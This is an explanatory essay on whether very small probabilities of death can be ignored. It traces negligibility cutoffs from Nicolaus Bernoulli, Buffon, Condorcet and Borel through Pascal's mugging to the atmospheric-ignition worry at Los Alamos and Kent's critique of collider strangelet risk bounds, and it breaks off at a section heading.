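# Can a Chance of Death Be Too Small to Matter? Negligibility Cutoffs from Bernoulli to AI Extinction Risk

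## What it means to say that a small chance of death counts for nothing

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, a cutoff is a probability below which a chooser treats a possible outcome as if it could not happen. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed such cutoffs since the eighteenth century, when the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small chances as zero. Some of them based their cutoff on everyday chances of dying. Writers on risk defend a similar rule, the de minimis principle, which lets a decision-maker ignore a sufficiently small risk.

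If an act gives each of 8 billion people a one in 10 million chance of death, the chance looks trivial to any one of them, but the expected number of deaths is 800. Someone who sets each person's chance to zero before adding them up counts no deaths, and would therefore conclude that even a very small benefit justifies the act.

### Probabilities, expected value and expected deaths

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an event is. It may be based on an observed frequency, such as the share of 40-year-olds who died last year, or it may express one person's degree of belief, which is often all we have for events without a track record. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities, or p(E or F) = p(E) + p(F) in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational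 Choice* (2022).

The expected value of an option X is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up:

EV(X) = Σ p(o) × v(o)

Here the sum runs over every possible outcome o of X, p(o) is the probability of that outcome and v(o) is its value. On the orthodox view, a rational person picks the option with the highest total. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares two charities. One saves a single life for certain. The other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, so it will probably save nobody. But its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so anyone who maximises expected value gives to it.

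A common argument for weighing outcomes by their probabilities is that, over a long run of similar choices, the average result almost certainly comes close to the expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis largely about ignoring small chances, objects that this depends on which gambles a person faces. If a prize is so improbable that it will almost certainly never arrive, however often a person tries for it, the same reasoning counts against trying.

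Two further quantities matter when the outcome is death. The per-person risk is the probability that one given individual dies from a stated cause over a stated period:

r = p(this person dies from this cause within this period)

Expected deaths are the sum of all the per-person risks, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, and with equal risks this is simply the number of people times the per-person risk:

expected deaths = N × r = 8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800

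The expected number of deaths can mislead because it is the same however the individual risks are correlated. If each person's fate is independent of everyone else's, the act will kill close to 800 people, and the chance that it kills nobody is about 1 in 10³⁴⁷. The 8 billion simultaneous trials already provide the long run that the usual argument appeals to. Now imagine a device that has a one in 10 million chance of killing everybody on Earth and is otherwise harmless. Each person's risk and the expected deaths are the same as before, but almost certainly nobody dies. Suppose someone ignores any chance below one in a million. Applying this cutoff to each person's own death would dismiss both dangers, while applying it to the event that anybody dies would dismiss only the device.

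A risk figure also means little without its period. The French naturalist Buffon set his cutoff at 1 in 10,000 because, as Kosonen reports, he took that to be the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, a chance he thought reasonable people ignore. A constant risk r, run independently over n periods, adds up to a probability of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At 1 in 10,000 a day, this gives about 3.6% over a year and about 31% over ten years, and few people would ignore either. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year gives only about 0.5% over fifty years. In the opening case, a risk of one in 10 million each time the act is performed means 800 expected deaths if somebody performs it once, but about 292,000 if they repeat it every day for a year.

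### Small, acceptable, negligible

A person who dismisses the one in 10 million chance might mean that it is small and so counts for little. This is consistent with expected value, which weights a chance of death in proportion to its size. Each person's chance contributes one ten-millionth of an expected death, so if 8 billion people each face it, the expected number of deaths is 800.

Or the person might mean that the risk is acceptable. Suppose the act is a worldwide vaccination that prevents 50,000 deaths. A health planner could well go ahead because the benefit outweighs the 800 deaths, but those deaths still count against the vaccination. If a rival vaccine prevents as many deaths and kills only 100 people, the planner has a strong reason to switch.

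Calling the risk negligible in this sense means leaving the 800 deaths out of the calculation. A planner who treats every per-person risk of this size as zero would find the two vaccines equally safe, and could choose the deadlier one because it costs a penny less per dose. This is the claim philosophers have argued over, and it is much stronger than the other two. Common usage obscures it, partly because "discounting" normally means reducing something by a certain amount, as economists do with later benefits. Kosonen points out that in this debate it means reducing a probability to zero.

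Among defenders of the idea, Bradley Monton argues that a rational person must ignore sufficiently small chances, while Nicholas Smith holds only that a rational person may. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* also makes ignoring some risks optional. It gives the chooser two procedures, one that counts every possibility and one that leaves out the risks that qualify as ignorable, and it permits any action that comes out best on either. A planner who insists on counting the 800 deaths therefore makes no mistake on the permissive view, but she does on Monton's if one in 10 million lies below her cutoff.

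There are also different reasons for ignoring a small chance. One is to save time, since nobody can work through every remote possibility before leaving the house. This is sensible, but it doesn't apply when the calculation is easy, and in the opening case the calculation is a single multiplication. Martin Smith defends the more ambitious claim that it can be rational to ignore a low risk even when this saves no effort, because weighing it would lead to a bad choice. His example is a choice between two grocery shops. The road to one of them passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there brings a very slightly higher chance of colliding with an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. The harm would be so vast that, even multiplied by this tiny probability, it could outweigh the differences in distance and price, and the shopper might end up driving to the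 farther, more expensive shop. Smith thinks that decision is intuitively irrational, or at least not rationally required.

It also matters whose death is in question. Monton treats the cutoff as a personal matter, within reason. Kosonen finds that plausible for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is better or worse overall. In her example of celebratory gunfire, someone fires into the air in a crowded place, and everyone feels a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit when the bullet lands is negligibly small, but it will very probably hit somebody. If each person may ignore the chance to themselves, the shot is better for every individual in the crowd, yet it is still wrong to fire. Kosonen concludes that anyone who discounts small chances to zero must give up the otherwise plausible principle that an option which is better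 for each person is better overall. She still allows people to think only of the individual when they choose for themselves, their family or their friends. The act this report opens with has the same structure, with 8 billion people in place of the crowd. Each of them might reasonably ignore the danger to themselves, but that does not settle whether someone may perform the act.

### The naive rule and what it is for

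Under the simplest method, the naive rule, the chooser ignores each outcome whose own probability is below the cutoff, divides each remaining probability by their total so that they sum to 1 again, and then maximises expected value. With a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, the chooser would treat a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning as certain to lose.

People want such a rule because, if we maximise expected value, a tiny chance of something vast can decide every choice. Kosonen shows this by extending the comparison of charities. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people is also worth 10 lives in expectation, and so is a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. Someone who maximises expected value must prefer the last gamble to saving one person for certain, and so lets that person die for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. The general view behind this choice is fanaticism: for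 any probability p above zero, however small, and any finite value u, there is some larger value U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain.

Fanaticism is hard to avoid. In a case that Kosonen takes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, a devil visits someone with one year left to live and offers ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. That seems worth taking. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², then a thousand with 0.999³, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the chance of getting them by about 0.1%. Stopping after ten trades would leave ten billion years at a probability of about 0.99. After some 50,000 trades the prize is 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is below 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die immediately. To avoid endorsing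 every trade, one must deny either that a big enough gain always makes up for a tiny loss of probability, or that a chain of improvements ends in something better than its start. The naive rule denies the first claim, because once a trade would push the probability of survival below the cutoff, no increase in the prize can compensate.

The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. In return the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man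 both can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days against a loss of one, and Pascal, who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on it, hands over the wallet. A more sceptical Pascal would also hand it over if he put some fixed chance, however small, on the mugger's being able to deliver any amount he named, because the mugger could promise more. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. Someone who follows the naive rule with a cutoff above 1 in 10 quadrillion has a reason to keep the wallet.

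The problem arises even without magic. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the source of the grocery-shop case, rebuilt the mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but real chance that an ordinary action affects it. Instead of adopting a cutoff, one could put an upper limit on value, since orthodox theory becomes fanatical only if value has no such limit, as Cibinel (2023) notes in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*. But extra lives then matter less and less as the limit approaches. Kosonen shows that it would then be better to save some very large number of people for certain than to have an almost certain chance of saving any larger number, however much larger. Those who find that intolerable have a reason to change the treatment of probabilities rather than the value of lives.

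*Pascal's mugging*, the EA Forum's reference entry on the topic, warns that people sometimes apply the label to any case with enormous stakes, when it also requires a minute probability. The chance that Bostrom's Pascal assigns to the mugger's promise is a billion times smaller than one in 10 million. So a person can use a cutoff to justify refusing to pay the mugger and still count every one of the 800 deaths.

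## 1713–1962: the first cutoffs, from Nicolaus Bernoulli to Borel

The proposal to treat small chances as zero began with a gambling puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli sent to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in a letter of September 1713. Nicolaus argued about it with other mathematicians for nearly twenty years. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli, a member of the academy at St Petersburg, later published it in a memoir that made it famous and, as Utah State University's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, gave it its name.

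In the version of the St Petersburg game that Kosonen uses, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, so $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second and $8 on the third. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ. The expected value is therefore

EV = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible toss adds one dollar to the game's expected value, and there is no last toss, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay everything she has to play once. But three times in four she would win $4 or less. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought few of us would pay even $25, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, many commentators agree with him. At that price, the player loses money fifteen times in sixteen.

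### Bernoulli counts small chances as nothing

Bernoulli's original version used a die and paid 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, depending on which throw produced the first six. He tried to find its value x with algebra. The player has a 1/6 chance of winning one coin on the first throw. Otherwise she faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = 1/6 + 5/6 × 2x, which gives x = −1/4. A game in which the player can only win can't have a negative value. The method fails because the expected winnings are infinite. It works when the prizes are 1, 2, 3, 4 coins and so on, where it gives a value of 6.

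In February 1714 Bernoulli told Montmort that the fault lay in the rule of multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. He wrote that cases with a very small probability should count as nothing, however much they would add to the expectation. He suspected that even the value of 6 was too high, and that a ticket in a big lottery with one or two large prizes is worth less than its share of the prize money. Montmort would not give up the rule. He promised a full answer but was still asking for more time at the end of 1716. Richard Pulskamp translated the letters in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

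The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer offered a different solution in 1728, using a coin and prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. He left the probabilities alone and changed the value of the money. He assumed that any sum above 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, would please him no more than 2²⁴ would, which makes the game worth 13 coins. If pleasure instead grows as the square root of the sum, the game is worth less than 3. Daniel Bernoulli's solution also changed the value of the money.

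Nicolaus thought this missed why people refuse to play. In his view, a sensible person won't pay 20 coins because she will almost certainly lose part of her stake and regards the remote chance of a great win as impossible, not because a hundred million would please her hardly more than ten million would. Pricing the game therefore requires knowing how small a probability must be to count as nothing, and he believed nobody could say. He wrote that there is no more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as nothing than a chance of 1/99, and that the boundary has a certain latitude that is hard to fix.

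So Nicolaus Bernoulli worked backwards from the refusal. Suppose the sensible person won't pay 20 coins because she is sure of winning less than 20. In Cramer's version, she must then treat a prize of 32 or more as impossible. The chance of such a prize is 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, so she counts a chance of 1/32 as nothing. But the chance of winning exactly 16 coins is also 1/32. The game is worth 2 coins if she ignores that chance too, and 2½, a quarter more, if she ignores only chances smaller than 1/32. Bernoulli gave Daniel the higher figure in 1732.

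This calculation has a further weakness, which Bernoulli half admitted when he called his reasoning not very exact. He took the refusal to pay 20 coins as given and derived the cutoff from it, so the cutoff can't also show that the refusal is reasonable. Cramer's complaint was that he could at least ask himself how much wealth he would care to have, while he could never determine the point at which a probability becomes zero. (His own ceiling was hardly exact either. He chose 2²⁴ over 20 million because it made the sum easier.)

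### Buffon looks for the number in a mortality table

Buffon learned of the game from Cramer on a visit to Geneva in 1730. He published his essay on it in 1777, and Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translate it into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Buffon thought he could find the number that Bernoulli had not found by looking for a risk that people already ignore.

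Buffon reasoned that nothing affects people more than the fear of death. If a chance of dying is too small to frighten a sensible person, then an equal chance of anything else, good or bad, should not move that person either. The mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day. A man of that age has mature judgement and long experience, and if he is well he does not fear dying before tomorrow. Buffon rounded the odds to get his cutoff of 1 in 10,000. He concluded that a man who hopes to win a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks is hoping for nothing. If the man insisted on buying a ticket every day, Buffon would have offered him an even bet that he would die before he won.

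Buffon used the same number in the other direction, to say when we may be "morally certain" of something, meaning certain enough for practical life. He assumed that each repetition of a constant natural effect doubles the odds that it will happen again, so after fourteen repetitions the odds are 16,384 to 1 and the doubt has fallen below his cutoff. This is a weak basis for certainty, because under the rule Laplace later proposed for such cases, fourteen successes in a row still leave a 1 in 16 chance that the next trial fails. A cutoff can't be more reliable than the probabilities compared with it, and here two reasonable-looking methods differ by a factor of about a thousand.

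Daniel Bernoulli proposed a smaller figure. Buffon had told him of the idea and printed his reply, dated 19 March 1762, in a footnote. Bernoulli approved of the method but pointed out that the table includes people who are already ill, and they do fear death. A healthy man's chance of dying within a day must therefore be lower than the table's average, and Bernoulli thought the principle led to 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Buffon conceded that the odds for a healthy man might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1 but saw no need to go as far as 100,000, and added that the difference did not affect his main conclusions.

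Buffon also answered two objections in the essay, both cases in which careful people act as if they might die today. Someone who accepts a friend's money for safekeeping makes a written note of it the same day, and someone who loves another person doesn't wait a day to take the steps that will secure that person's happiness. Buffon replied that they do this out of honesty, or for the other person's peace of mind, and not from fear of death. But if there were really no chance that the note's author would die before returning the money, the friend would have nothing to be reassured about. So the example suggests that a chance someone properly ignores on her own account can still matter when another person would bear the loss.

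The other objection was that hope seems to survive at lower probabilities than fear does, so a measure taken from one shouldn't apply to the other. Buffon answered that he was measuring the reasons for hope and fear, not the feelings. That distinction is sensible, but his evidence for the cutoff is still about feelings, since it rests on a healthy man of 56 not feeling fear.

### What Buffon thought the game was worth

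With prizes of 2ⁿ dollars, the bare rule keeps every toss whose probability reaches the cutoff and drops the rest. The chance that the first head comes on toss 13 is 1 in 8,192, and on toss 14 it is 1 in 16,384. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 therefore keeps thirteen tosses at a dollar each and values the game at about $13. (The rescaling that the naive rule also requires adds less than a cent.)

Buffon's prizes began at one écu, a French silver coin, so each toss adds half an écu and the rule alone would give 6½. He settled on 5, taking other considerations into account. He observed that after the thirtieth toss the player would be owed more money than there was in France, which brings the infinite price down to 15 écus. Like Cramer, he held that each further écu is worth less to its owner. He also had a child play the game 2,048 times, which produced 10,057 écus, or just under 5 a game.

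His last argument for 5 écus used a different cutoff. Since people fear death far more than they fear or hope for other things, he wrote, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is already almost nothing when the stakes are lower. He then counted ten tosses, although the tenth has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and strictly falls below that cutoff. His cutoff depends on the stakes, whereas Monton's modern proposal, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, sets very small probabilities to zero whatever is at stake. If the cutoff falls as the stakes rise, a large enough stake might always push it below any given probability, and then no chance of a catastrophe would be too small to count.

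### Condorcet compares two ages

Later writers credit the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and politician, with a cutoff of 1 in 144,768. Like Buffon, he used the chance of dying within a day, but he took the difference between that chance at two ages. He argued that because the older man is slightly more likely to die today than the younger one but no more anxious about it, an increase in risk of that size makes no impression on a sensible person.

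This is a better question than Buffon's. Most decisions add to an existing risk, and knowing that a man is calm about his total risk tells us little about how he would react to an increase. But Condorcet's cutoff has its own problem, because a man passes through many such increases between youth and old age, and together they raise his daily risk of death from negligible to serious.

Condorcet did not always ignore chances below 1 in 144,768, the cutoff that carries his name. His *Élémens du calcul des probabilités*, published in 1805, eleven years after his death, discusses a St Petersburg game limited to 36 tosses, with prizes starting at one denier. The calculated price of playing is 18 deniers, less than a tenth of a livre. The person who runs the game collects this price and must pay out many millions of livres if the game goes to the last toss. Condorcet thought nobody in his senses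 would risk such a fortune for 18 deniers, because the danger, though very small, is real. The chance of having to pay the top prize is about 1 in 69 billion, and the chance of losing at least a sixty-fourth of that sum is about 1 in 500 million. Both are thousands of times smaller than the cutoff.

His solution in the *Élémens* doesn't use a cutoff. He argued that expected value gives a fair price only to someone who can repeat the game often enough for gains and losses to even out, and that a sensible person should decline a gamble she can't repeat that often. This suits a merchant who makes many voyages, but it doesn't help much with a chance of death, because the person who dies can't make up the loss in a later round.

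### Borel's three scales

The French mathematician Émile Borel, who helped found modern probability theory, took up the question in the twentieth century in books for general readers. One of them appeared in English in 1962 as *Probabilities and Life*. He held that events of sufficiently small probability don't happen, and he gave different limits for different purposes.

The website TalkOrigins, which discusses Borel because creationists often cite his rule, explains how he reached the first two limits. Before the Second World War, road accidents in Paris killed people at a rate of one per million, so he called a probability of one in a million negligible on the human scale. That must be a daily rate, since one per million a year would have meant only about three road deaths a year in the whole city. Over fifty years, the daily risk adds up to about 1.8%. For the terrestrial scale, Borel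 divided one in a million by a billion, roughly the number of people then alive, and got 10⁻¹⁵. For the cosmic scale, which covers the part of the universe our instruments can reach, he proposed 10⁻⁵⁰.

Dividing by the population means that an event negligible on the terrestrial scale almost certainly won't happen to anyone on Earth. If each of a billion people has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of suffering some accident, the chance that it happens to anybody is about one in a million. The one in 10 million chance of death in the opening case is below Borel's limit for one person but a hundred million times above his limit for the world. Someone could use Borel's limits to justify ignoring it only by choosing the human scale, which is the wrong scale for an act that affects everybody.

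Bernoulli's worry about 1/99 and 1/100 applies to these limits too. According to a passage on MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics website, Borel described the ancient puzzle of the heap. One grain of wheat is not a pile and a hundred million grains are, but nobody can claim that 325,647 grains are not a pile while 325,648 are. People can talk about piles while agreeing only on the extremes, but anyone adding up expected deaths must either include or exclude each term.

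The St Petersburg game comes out as follows under each proposal, with prizes of 2ⁿ dollars and the bare rule throughout.

| Cutoff | Proposed by | Last toss counted | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | 13th | $13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Daniel Bernoulli | 16th | $16 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | 17th | $17 |
| 1 in a million | Borel, human scale | 19th | $19 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | Borel, terrestrial scale | 49th | $49 |
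| 10⁻⁵⁰ | Borel, cosmic scale | 166th | $166 |

A cutoff a thousand times smaller adds only about ten dollars, because the prizes double as fast as the chances halve. Any cutoff from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 million gives a price below Hacking's $25, so we can't use the game to decide which is right. Buffon could therefore dismiss Daniel Bernoulli's correction without much harm. The choice would matter a great deal for deaths, however. If 8 billion people each face a risk of 1 in 50,000, the expected number of deaths is 160,000. Buffon's cutoff sets that number to zero, while Bernoulli's and Condorcet's leave it unchanged.

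The bare rule also ignores more than it appears to. Under Buffon's cutoff, the chance that the game ends on any particular toss after the thirteenth is too small to count, but the chance that it goes beyond the thirteenth toss at all is 1 in 8,192, which is above the cutoff. Nicolaus Bernoulli had avoided this in 1728 by adding up the chances of all the large prizes before deciding whether to ignore them. With his method and Buffon's cutoff, the game is worth $14, a dollar more than under Buffon's rule. The difference is this small only because each toss adds so little to the game's value.

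### Does calm about a risk show that it counts for nothing?

Buffon, Condorcet and Borel each start from a chance of dying that reasonable people don't worry about, and conclude that a chance that small has no weight in a decision. This doesn't follow from the lack of worry alone, because people may be unworried by a risk for reasons that have little to do with its weight.

The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), agreed with Buffon that people are calm about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but attributed this to "thoughtlessness", not reflection. He imagined a public lottery to choose somebody for immediate death, with our name on one of the ten thousand tickets, and asked whether we should be "perfectly easy". Buffon had described almost the same draw, and claimed that even the weakest man would take part without emotion if there were ten thousand tickets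 of life to one of death. Most readers will side with Gibbon, but that doesn't quite refute Buffon, because a vivid danger can frighten people more than it should. The lottery does show that the same person can be calm about this chance in one setting and alarmed by it in another. Anyone who uses the calm as evidence that the chance is negligible has to explain why the alarm isn't evidence that it matters.

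There may also be nothing anyone can do about the risk. Buffon's man of 56 can't eliminate his chance of dying today, and worrying about it would only spoil his day, so he has good reason not to worry. But if he could remove the risk for a penny, he would surely pay, and he would be right to.

The Parisians went out because they were used to the traffic, and because working and seeing friends was worth far more than avoiding a one in a million chance of being run over. So they found the risk acceptable, not negligible. People do take precautions against risks this small when the precautions are easy. For example, they fasten a seat belt for a ten-minute drive, on which the chance of a fatal crash is well below one in a million.

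A defender of the cutoffs might reply that the seat belt and the penny are only for peace of mind. That doesn't apply to the previous section's health planner, who is choosing between two vaccines, the deadlier of which is a penny cheaper. The people vaccinated need never hear of the choice, so their peace of mind is not at stake, yet under Buffon's cutoff the planner should save the penny. Very few people would call that reasonable, so anyone who does can hardly justify the cutoff by what reasonable people ignore.

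The argument depends heavily on the word "reasonable". If it just means sober adults, Buffon and Borel have reported how such people feel, and sober adults can be mistaken about small probabilities. If it means people who give each risk its proper weight, we need to know the proper weight before we can identify them. Buffon's fact is still useful against a theory that would have healthy people dread the next 24 hours, but expected value isn't such a theory, since it gives so small a chance of death a correspondingly small weight.

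The treatise *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* noted that Buffon's and Condorcet's results were far apart and called any such fraction arbitrary. It allowed that each man might find it useful to work out what risk "his own temperament enables him to disregard". That is reasonable enough for risks to one's own life, but a person's temperament doesn't determine what risks she may impose on others.

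## 1942–2010: physicists judge whether a small chance of ending the world can be ignored

Buffon and Borel started from risks that people take for themselves. In 1942 the physicists planning the atomic bomb had to consider a risk they would be taking for everyone. One of them, Edward Teller, asked a small group at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If a bomb started enough of these reactions, they might heat the surrounding air and spread through the whole atmosphere.

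Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, recalled what happened next in an interview printed in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found that this was "just incredibly unlikely".

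### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic test. They reasoned that burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and radiate it away. Where the three were unsure of a quantity, they assumed a value that made ignition more likely. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so in their worst case every collision caused a reaction. Even so, they found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which only bombs much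 larger than those then planned could produce.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allowed a "distant probability" that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They did not give a numerical probability of disaster.

The number usually attached to the episode comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with Compton in a newspaper supplement in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), she reported that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

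There are good reasons to doubt this. Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive a probability. Bethe told him, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Philip Ball adds in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 book almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. In favor of Buck's account, Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected it, even though it portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity.

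Bethe came to think that assigning any probability to ignition was a mistake, because it was impossible. He had been less certain soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely".

If Compton did set the limit, he was saying how much risk was acceptable to beat Germany to the bomb, not that the risk was negligible. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. The cutoffs of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet would all have rounded that chance to zero.

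### Colliders and the evidence from cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it would make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but added as an afterthought that the collisions might produce "strangelets", lumps of a new stable form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press reported the idea anyway.

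Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth physicist reviewed the dangers for the laboratory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They rejected the black hole because gravity in these collisions would be at most about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force. They also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays, the fast particles that fly through space, have collided about 10⁴⁷ times at comparable energies in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none of those collisions has destroyed us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so they put the chance of this disaster below 2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

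Strangelets were harder to dismiss. A strangelet would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If one were stable and negatively charged, it would attract and absorb nuclei, perhaps growing until it had consumed the Earth. There are theoretical reasons to doubt each step, and Jaffe and colleagues also pointed to the Moon, where iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron in the surface about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter.

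Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a possible gap in the Moon argument. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, a strangelet they produce may fly on at nearly the speed of light and break up in later collisions. In RHIC the two nuclei meet head on, so a strangelet could be almost stationary and survive. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Dangerous strangelets made slowly moving there would drift into the gas from which stars form, and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a galaxy, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to less than 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

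### Kent multiplies by six billion

Dar and colleagues called this bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the bound on the total risk reaches 1 after 500 million years, so it no longer rules out anything. Kent pointed out this mistake and then multiplied the bounds by the six billion people alive at the time.

| Bound on the chance of disaster over ten years | Who derived it | Expected deaths at the bound |
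|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 0.12 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Dar and colleagues, Earth destroyed quickly | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Dar and colleagues, Earth destroyed slowly | 12,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk may well be zero. He left aside the theoretical case against strangelets to ask whether the bounds alone could reassure people, as both groups had first suggested.

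A chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, is close to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, and hardly anyone worries about that. Buffon would have taken this as reason enough to ignore the risk. Kent relied on two assumptions that are common in risk analysis. The first is that a chance p of some harm is at least as bad as p times that harm, so a one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least a fifty-millionth as bad as killing them. The second is that each further death is at least as bad as the one before, so killing 120 people is at most a fifty-millionth as bad as killing six billion. The chance is therefore at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, and Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were sure to do that.

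Someone who thinks tiny chances count for nothing will reject the first assumption, so this argument can't persuade them. Kent also compared the bounds with existing policy. Britain's radiation protection board limited a nuclear waste site's yearly risk of killing about five people to roughly one in a million. Scaling this to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which happens to equal Borel's terrestrial limit. Counting the 10¹⁷ lives that might be lived in the Earth's remaining billion years would lower the limit to about 10⁻²².

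A regulator could avoid the comparison by ignoring any risk below a fixed cutoff between the two, such as one in 100 million a year. It would then protect five people from a one-in-a-million risk but ignore a risk to six billion people that carried up to 60 expected deaths a year. This safety policy would be consistent but very odd.

The reviewers replied in different ways. Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova bound and led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was right that strangelets would never kill exactly 120 people, and neither would the device that might kill everybody at once, but this doesn't show that the danger can be ignored.

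Jaffe and colleagues, the Brookhaven reviewers, conceded more. Their first version described a worst-case bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they dropped the phrase, declined to say what limit would be acceptable and relied on the physics. They also accepted, as Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that none of the empirical bounds would cover strangelets with unlucky properties. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay before it could reach a star. The reviewers answered that such loopholes weaken the bounds without making a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

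Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial risk of extinction if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. Everyone dies of something, but we would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent on the grounds that far more people die of other causes. He gave more weight to the argument that physics brings benefits, perhaps including discoveries that save many lives. Those benefits could make a risk worth taking, but they would not make it negligible.

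### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

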